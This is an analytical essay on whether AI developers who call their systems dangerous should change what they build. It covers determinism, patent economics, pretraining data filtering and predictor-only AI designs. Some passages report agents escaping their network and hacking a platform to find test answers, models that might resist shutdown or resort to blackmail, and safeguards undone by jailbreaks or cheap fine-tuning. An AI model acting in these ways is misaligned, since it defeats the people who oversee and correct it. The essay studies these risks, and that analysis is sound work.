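# Whether developers who judge their AI systems dangerous should change what they build

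## The developers who call their systems dangerous, and the question this raises

Frontier developers train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders say the technology could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction, yet their companies keep building it. In 2023 the chief executives of all three signed a one-sentence statement about this risk. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the statement ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A developer that believes this has to ask whether it should build something else, build the same thing differently, or stop.

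The question reached the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability in almost every field.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it, not that it is a sham. He also argued that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private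 companies should not take such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and has stayed there, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* prints both men's posts at length. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, which then do the same. His figure is therefore a forecast about systems that nobody has yet built. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) wrongly combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, producing a claim that neither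 man had made.

Much of the press, including Thompson (2026) in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, then asked why people at these companies are building AI if they think they may destroy the world. In July more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter about a "real risk" that AI development could outrun human understanding and control. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Thompson observed that most of the signatories then went back to work on more powerful models. Coxon's explanation was that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic have, but feel they must build powerful AI first because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

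In October Anthropic repeated the warning in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It still went public in November, in an $81 billion offering.

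### How a frontier model is made and used

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and in the process picks up language, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. Nobody programs these abilities in one by one, so the developer does not know beforehand exactly which ones the model will gain. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic conceded in a draft of its prospectus that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that these may go unnoticed until after release.

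A freshly pretrained model is not very useful as a product. The developer then trains it on examples of the desired behaviour. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, which involves setting the model tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. This later training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Errors can enter here too, because the training rewards whatever the scoring measures, which may differ from what the developer intended.

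The developer then tests the model and deploys it. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Deployment can be external, meaning use by customers, or internal, meaning use inside the company, for instance on its own code and research. Internal deployment often comes earlier and gets less outside attention. By September Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks within the company, a figure that critics cite in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. People who fear misuse by outsiders will look mainly at the release to customers, while those who fear recursive self-improvement have to look earlier, at internal use, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released.

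Misuse is harm people do with a model that works as its makers intended. Anthropic's own examples are cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. Anthropic told investors that models might "resist shutdown" or try something resembling blackmail to stay in operation. The incident that most alarmed people in 2026 happened in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, looking for the answers to a test, exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of their network and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. This was a partial loss of control, because the agents went beyond the limits OpenAI had set for them but were far from being a system nobody can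 ever switch off.

Another danger is that companies racing to build new models may produce them faster than they can produce safeguards, which would make misuse and loss of control more likely. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Recursive self-improvement would be the extreme version of this race. Coxon told the news agency AFP that it could compress decades of research into months, as reported in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

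### The argument in steps

The case that such a developer should change course runs like this:

1. The developer judges that the system it is building, or the path that system is on, carries a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. The developer could do otherwise: build a different system, train or release this one differently, wait, or stop.
3. Doing otherwise would lower the expected harm. Or, if it would not, the developer owes the change anyway, as a person may have a duty to stay out of a wrong that others will commit regardless.
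4. So the developer should change what it builds.

A lower figure than Hubinger's would be enough for Step 1. The Irish Times cites a study in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with above-average prediction records) and other experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected toll of some 30 million deaths. A single company's share of this industry-wide risk would be smaller, but it still seems hard to call negligible.

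Hubinger's remark that present models carry low risk is a more awkward problem. A developer can consistently say that today's product is safe enough and that the danger is a few generations away. Whether step 1 still applies to that developer depends on what it is using today's product for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan centered on recursive self-improvement, which claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. On that reading, Anthropic is using the low-risk model to reach the high-risk one, and the judgement of danger applies to the whole course of development.

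Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion also requires that the change not give up something that matters more. Down To Earth lays out three reasons developers usually offer for carrying on. The first is that the benefits, such as cures for diseases and a more productive economy, outweigh the risk, which directly challenges this requirement. The second is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without real systems to study, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's practice of releasing each model and learning from its problems. The third is that if a careful company slows down, a less careful one gets there first. Anthropic adds to this its "Race to the Top", the hope that market pressure will lead competitors to copy a good example. The second and third reasons deny that restraint would lower the harm, so they are objections to step 3.

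The parties to the September dispute differ in how much of the argument they accept. Coxon accepts all of it, and in November he said that Anthropic should refuse to do recursive self-improvement. He also said that only political action will slow the companies, so he does not seem to expect the argument to change what they do. Anthropic accepts that the danger is real but disputes step 3. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, because it thinks pacing works only across the industry. Hubinger's position looks similar. Stanciuc calls the result a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved appears to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone. A Slate writer quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* was less forgiving and called this kind of thinking a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk".

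Others reject the premise of danger. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to resemble earlier technologies. They also dispute step 3, since drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if their view is right.

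### Whether the developers mean it, and whether they could know

Some critics think the warnings are salesmanship. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, urges readers not to trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), suggests that the prospectus warning may be prudence, a way to distract investors from losses, or "doom-bragging", which advertises the product's power. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that even doomsayers independent of the companies have given them free publicity.

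The evidence is mixed, but on balance it suggests that the developers mean their warnings. Coxon says that senior people tone their fears down for the press and voice them in private. That is one man's testimony, though he left before his Anthropic shares had fully vested. He kept his OpenAI equity, however, and pledged its value to AI safety groups only after public ridicule. OpenAI's Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, then left extinction out of the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023, an omission that would make little sense if the warnings were hype. Mowshowitz finds the same habit in the S-1, where Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. The warning's presence there proves little, because the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors.

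The developers' conduct is harder to interpret. Amodei has defended Anthropic by citing costly choices, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost the company a good deal, but suspects that other considerations compelled several of them. Critics point to some $500 billion in deals for computing power, and to the company's decision to drop its promise to slow or stop on its own if safety assurance fell short. A company that believed in the danger and also badly wanted to win would probably do all of these things.

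Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the race to superintelligence halted, think AI leaders' motives for warning of danger are beside the point. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a danger may be real even if talking about it is profitable.

The more serious doubt is whether developers have special knowledge of where AI will lead. The science writer Philip Ball was dismayed at how little anyone had asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that the industry has set the terms of debate and that the public assumes the makers of a technology know best where it leads. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The Washington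 Post's editorial board argued, in a passage The Week quotes, that people close to AI have no special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will become, or of how society will adapt. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company in 2025, so readers who discount claims because of the speaker's interests have reason to discount this one too. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test.

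The critics are largely right about the numbers. Researchers learn a lot from training models about how they fail in training, but much less about how a world containing superintelligence would go. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, called 10% "not unreasonable" but also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also reports a forecasting project in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. But a badly grounded estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and Vermeer and his RAND colleagues conceded that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

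Whether the forecast is true matters less to the argument about developers than it first appears, because step 1 concerns the developer's own judgement. An engineer who believes her bridge may fall cannot defend opening it by pointing to strangers who think it sound. A developer that sincerely believes its systems are dangerous must likewise answer for acting against that belief. If the belief is insincere, the developer must answer for misleading the public, and since October its investors, about a very serious matter. If the belief is sincere but poorly grounded, the developer must find better grounds or withdraw the claim as publicly as it made it.

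This reply shows only that a developer is inconsistent, and the developer could resolve the inconsistency by ceasing to believe in the danger. It also doesn't show that changing what the developer builds would do any good. A legislator deciding whether to constrain the whole industry needs evidence that is independent of the industry's own fears.

Some of the sceptics' best points support step 2 of the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Hiltzik quotes, blames the Hugging Face attack on "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) likewise traces the year's incidents to lapses in oversight and engineering that known security practices could mitigate. If that is so, the companies had other ways to build and test, and did not use them. Ball objects to treating technical advance as "tantamount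 to an inevitable law of nature". He means this as a reason to distrust people who predict doom, but anyone who tells a developer to build something else must also believe that technical advance is not inevitable.

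## Whether the direction of a technology can be chosen

A developer can build something else only if the direction of a technology can be chosen, and many people think it can't. This view is called technological determinism: technology advances largely along its own path, and societies adapt to whatever arrives. Critics reply that demand for a technology comes before the technology itself. In an example from EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, drug companies develop a treatment because people are already ill.

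The question is hard partly because calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that somebody will build it, that it will arrive around a certain date, that it will take a certain form, or that people will have to live with it under certain rules. One of these can be true without the others, as the history of the car shows. Once engineers had compact engines, somebody was probably going to put one on a carriage, but it is much less obvious that this had to happen in the 1880s. The form stayed open for years afterwards, and in 1900 American makers built more steam and electric cars than petrol ones. Each country also wrote its own rules on licences, speed and fuel tax, which still differ a great deal.

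An argument that somebody will build advanced AI does not establish when they will build it, how, or under what laws. These questions do affect one another, though. A developer in a hurry uses whatever design is available, so timing can determine the design.

### The case that the path is fixed

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a careful version of the claim that if a technology can be built, somebody will build it. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work more or less ceases. On this view, neglecting a line of research only postpones the result, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort, or else opens another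 route. Bostrom granted that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but unreachable with any amount of effort, or researchers might simply never develop the one technology that provides it.

Even if the conjecture is true, it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Bostrom himself wrote that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture around them, individual choices and chance, and that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it. The danger in step 1 of the developers' argument is a very capable system that nobody can control. That danger is not a capability in Bostrom's sense, and the conjecture does not imply that the first very capable system must be uncontrolled.

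Simultaneous invention seems to support a stronger claim, that once the ingredients for an invention exist, losing any one inventor would delay it only a little. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Their list is biased, since it contains only inventions that somebody made. The duplicates could also differ in ways that mattered. British mathematicians stuck to Newton's notation for about a century and fell behind colleagues on the continent who used Leibniz's.

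In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism that could keep technology on its path against people's wishes. He called it military-economic adaptationism. States and firms adopt different technologies. Those whose technologies make them stronger or richer conquer, outsell or outlast the others, and the remaining rivals copy them to keep up. Over time, powerful technologies spread everywhere, whether or not anyone wanted them. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, had made a similar argument about whole societies, that better technology raises a society's chance of surviving conflict without guaranteeing it. Dafoe thought his mechanism could reconcile determinists and their critics, since determinism may hold over long periods and large systems even though close study of particular people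 and decisions clearly shows choice.

I think this is the hardest argument for an optimist about choice to answer, and the companies' own "if we stop, a rival gets there first" is a small version of it. But the pressure on states and firms varies over time. Firms also compete for whatever buyers and governments reward, so changing the rewards changes which technologies win. And the mechanism is selection by survival, which can explain why everyone would race towards a technology that might kill the winner too, but gives no reason to think racing would leave them better off.

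### The case that it is open

Scholars of the social shaping of technology start by looking closely at how particular technologies developed. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle is a standard example. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s suited athletic young men, who liked the speed and the risk, while many women and older riders found it dangerous. Makers tried a range of designs before most of them settled on the low "safety" bicycle with air-filled tyres. Who counted as a customer clearly affected the design, but so did physics, because air tyres turned out to be faster.

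In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner examined who gained from a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed. It cut costs, but only large growers could use it profitably, and it needed a tougher, less tasty tomato. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. A public university had chosen a direction, but hardly anyone had treated it as a choice. He also thought that some technologies leave little freedom once they are adopted. For example, a state with atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command, whatever its politics. If he is right, choosing a technology's form can also settle some of the rules for controlling it.

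Dotson (2015), who builds on Winner's work, considers how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. That belief can itself help make them so. During the September dispute, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) wrote in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that predictions fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. An executive who announces that his product will be the most important in history is selling it, and customers who buy it because they believe him help make the prediction true. Véliz notes that "spy glasses" have failed in the market before and that the public can make them fail again. She wants AI that uses less energy, does not make things up and respects her autonomy, rather than a general slowdown in AI.

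Her argument works well for things people buy. It works less well for a model that a company uses internally to build the next one, because customers can't refuse that model directly. However, it may apply to the developers themselves, since a company that builds because it is certain its rivals will build is also one of the companies those rivals are certain will build.

People who fear AI can try to build a safer system before someone else builds a ruinous one, or they can try to keep anyone from building ruinous systems, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they had given the second option too little attention. Against the idea that technology follows an inevitable path, she listed technologies that people could have developed but did not, or developed decades late, including human cloning, geoengineering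 and vaccines against group A streptococcus. Such a list is probably too short, since technologies that never appear leave historians little to study. But regulators, professional norms and public distaste were the main restraints in these cases, and none of the technologies offered a company or an army the kind of advantage that frontier AI seems to offer. Recombinant DNA, nuclear fission and CFCs are harder tests of whether people can choose a technology's direction.

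Grace (2024), in *The first future and the best future*, added a reason for care that does not depend on extinction. The systems people build now shape the next ones, so an early change in direction may determine where the technology ends up. She would expect events to unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were a brain emulation rather than a GPT-like model. Economists call this path dependence. Nobody can yet test it for advanced AI, but there is a good measurement of it for cars.

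### What fuel prices did to car patents

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examines whether higher fuel prices turn inventors away from the internal combustion engine ("dirty" technology) and towards electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles ("clean" technology). Economists call such a shift directed technical change. The paper measures invention by counting patents. To screen out trivial ones, it includes only inventions patented at all three major offices, in Europe, Japan and the United States, which leaves 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

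Aghion and colleagues had to separate the effect of fuel prices from everything else that changed in those years. To do this, they used the differences in which markets carmakers depend on. Fuel prices moved differently across the 25 countries in their data, largely because of tax, and an American tax rise matters more to a firm that sells mainly in America. So they gave each firm its own fuel price, an average of national prices weighted by where the firm had sought patents between 1965 and 1985 and by the size of each economy. The weights predate the period of the analysis, 1986 to 2005, so later inventions cannot have influenced them. Aghion and colleagues then followed 3,412 patent holders, mostly firms, while controlling for each one's fixed characteristics, for shocks common to everyone in a given year, and for national income.

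Leaving out the controls, the model for clean patents looks like this, and there is a matching one for dirty patents:

clean patents = exp(a·ln fuel price + b·ln own clean stock + c·ln own dirty stock + d·ln others' clean stock + e·ln others' dirty stock)

A firm's "stock" is its accumulated past patents, with each patent losing 20% of its weight a year. The others' stocks are other firms' patents, weighted towards the countries where the firm's own inventors work. All these values are from the year before. Each coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1% change in the price or stock. The table shows what Aghion and colleagues' estimates imply for a 10% rise.

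| 10% rise in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price, tax included | about +10% | about −6% |
| Firm's own clean stock | +3.1% | no clear effect |
| Firm's own dirty stock | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean stock | +2.7% | −0.9% (weak evidence) |
| Other firms' dirty stock | −1.7% | +1.5% |

Prices and a firm's past inventions both strongly affected what it patented. A firm with many engine patents later patented more in every category, but the effect on engine patents was four times as large as the effect on clean ones. Firms also followed what other inventors nearby were doing.

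Most of the authors' checks support the price effect, though its size is uncertain. When fuel taxes are used instead of full fuel prices, a 10% rise is associated with only about 4% more clean patents, and under one older statistical method the effect on clean patents is not significant. The authors think that method is unsuitable because its assumptions conflict with a model in which past patents influence future ones. Electricity prices had the opposite relationship with clean patents, which is some evidence that the study did not simply pick up a general rise in concern about the climate.

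Aghion and colleagues also ran the model forward from 2005, as a rough exploration and not a forecast. With fuel prices unchanged, the world's stock of clean patents overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent 10% price rise, this still did not happen before 2030, but with a 40% rise it happened in 2020. When they removed the influence of past patents from the model, the same 40% rise had a much smaller effect. So the influence of past patents protects the established technology until a strong enough push shifts innovation away from it, and then speeds up its replacement.

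*Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, a later working paper by Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), found that emissions standards were a very robust driver of clean car patents, especially for electric and hydrogen vehicles. It covered patents from 2000 to 2016 and measured the standards by how far the average carmaker had to cut emissions to meet the latest binding target. Fuel taxes also seemed to increase clean patenting, but fuel prices net of tax did not. The paper found no evidence that standards or taxes reduced dirty invention. The 2016 study had found no effect from emission rules, but it used an index of rules on local air pollution, which did not require carmakers to cut carbon dioxide.

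Public attitudes also matter. In another study, of 8,562 firms in the car sector, Aghion and other co-authors found that firms more exposed to pro-environmental attitudes were more likely to innovate in the clean direction, especially where competition was stronger. Competition in this market amplified the effect of what customers cared about, which fits badly with the idea that it always drives firms down one path.

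### Acting before anyone knows the harm

If early choices about a technology matter most, people should choose its direction early, when they know least about it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought its worst problem was the dust from untarred roads.

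The car patents suggest that waiting makes a technology harder to redirect. Because the stock of dirty knowledge was so much larger than the clean stock, Aghion and colleagues argued for strong action at once, which governments could relax as clean knowledge built up. AI seems to face both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, since training still produces surprises and the companies' deals for computing power already tie them to the present kind of model. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse later. This is sensible, but hard to follow for a company that thinks it is in a race.

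Another response is differential development, which means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that, say, a vaccine platform is ready before the tools for designing new pathogens are common. Bostrom proposed the principle, and the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* describes it as influencing the order in which capabilities arrive. It suits someone who accepts his completion conjecture, because it doesn't require anyone to hold a technology back forever, and a temporary delay helps if people use the time to build protection.

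In practice, it is hard to tell which technologies are protective. Aghion and colleagues faced this problem with patents for more efficient combustion engines, which they called "grey". A more efficient engine burns less fuel per mile but also makes a petrol car a better buy, so total emissions could rise or fall. They cite a finding that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80%. Government research subsidies were associated with more grey patents and had no clear effect on clean ones. Some AI safety work may well be grey too. Training that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell and quicker to spread, and a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

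### Amodei's claim that the risk depends on choices

In November, Anthropic's chief executive based his case for building AI on the view that its direction is open. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. In his account, the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also argues for differential development, on the grounds that AI systems "pointed in the right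 direction" will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Amodei treats the form of AI and the rules around it as open to choice. He thinks developers can and should slow down somewhat, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Only the point about authoritarian states concerns feasibility, and it is essentially Dafoe's argument. It is consistent to hold that competition makes powerful AI unavoidable but leaves its design open. However, competition also affects design, since a developer that skips burdensome precautions may gain on one that takes them.

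There is some evidence that developers can choose what form AI takes. *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that the technology does not require constant retraining at the largest possible scale, and that American companies do this because of market incentives. Chinese developers, who have restricted access to the best chips, give away smaller and cheaper models. Swiss public institutions built the model Apertus using licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. These examples show that people can build AI differently, but not that they can do so and stay at the frontier. Nor is a small model that anyone can download obviously safer.

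Amodei states that the right choices can make the risks "very small". For choices to lower the risk reliably, developers must be free to choose and must also know which options are safer. Hubinger admitted that there is no plan yet for superintelligence, so Amodei's statement is as much a hope that developers will gain this knowledge as a claim that they are free to choose.

His sentence about choices covers everyone who builds or governs AI, and the evidence from cars also concerns collective change. Carmakers changed direction in response to a price or a rule that applied to every firm in a market. One firm's influence on the others was real but small. The ten largest holders of clean patents together held 35.6% of them. If a firm with 4% had doubled its stock, the pool available to other firms would have grown by about 4%, ignoring geography, and on the 2016 estimates their clean patents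 would have risen by roughly 1%. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so one company's example might have more influence there. But these studies did not test what happens when a carmaker changes direction by its own decision while prices and rules stay the same.

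## What a developer can change in design and release

A frontier developer acting alone can change what its model learns, what kind of system the developer builds, or who can use the system. Researchers have good measurements only for changes to what a model learns. A mathematical argument supports the main proposal for a different kind of system, but no working version exists at frontier scale. Developers already commonly restrict who can use a model.

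### Taking dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model learns facts about viruses and poisons from the text used in pretraining. Developers usually deal with this afterwards, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by running separate programs, called classifiers, to block them. The knowledge stays in the model, and people who find the right trick (a "jailbreak") can still get at it. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone can then train such an "open-weight" model further (fine-tuning), and a few hundred steps of this usually undo its safeguards.

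Data filtering removes dangerous text before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), with and without a filter. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This step cleared more than 90% of documents with almost no computation, and a small language model then classified the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

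O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. Nobody tested whether the models could help make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing would get 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given safeguards only after pretraining.

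Anthropic's own test had weaker results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss elsewhere.

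Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which had been in doubt because a model might need to recognise a dangerous subject to decline it.

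However, a filter that is hard to undo by the standards of this field can still be cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with up to 3 billion weights. The largest model became noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and no worse on other proteins. But most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, with almost none in the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80.

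The computing bill doesn't include the cost of getting the right data, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the real obstacle for an attacker. They note that the data and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. Their argument is reasonable for weapons knowledge that few people have written down, but much weaker for viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases.

Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information. Filtered models did well on a test that included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool may be able to look up what filtering removed. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects stopped them from doing well on this test. None of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

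Filtering also removes some useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous biology, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. The paper tests another method, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model and deletes that part after training. This coped better with badly labelled data but slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by giving each dangerous subject its own removable module. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of a model, so a developer could include the virology module for a vetted laboratory and remove it for the public. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic,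 which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Filtering training data also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, points out that a filter can suppress any information its owner dislikes. Outsiders would have trouble telling if this happened, because developers disclose so little. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for an open-weight model.

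Filtering offers much less protection against loss of control than against misuse, because loss of control depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from almost any text. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers, but they did not test the idea.

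### Building a predictor instead of an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and his co-authors argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers should build a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to agents, which choose actions to bring about particular results. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely things are and have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

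*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in more detail. The design starts with the training data. If a web page claims that a drug cures cancer, the data would record only who made the claim and when. The system must separately estimate, from all the evidence, whether the drug works. The aim is for the system to explain what people write without learning to imitate them, because people have drives such as self-preservation that a model might copy.

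The other main requirement is that training must never reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so training would give it no reason to influence events. The requirement rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to turn models into agents.

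Such a predictor could still check the actions of an ordinary agent. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on building safety in from the start, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits, the likely harms and its own uncertainty, and the surrounding software allows the patch only if these estimates meet thresholds that people set beforehand.

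Bengio and colleagues back the design with a mathematical bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose predictors were drawn at random, before any training, and grouped by how well they fit the data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. As a made-up example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

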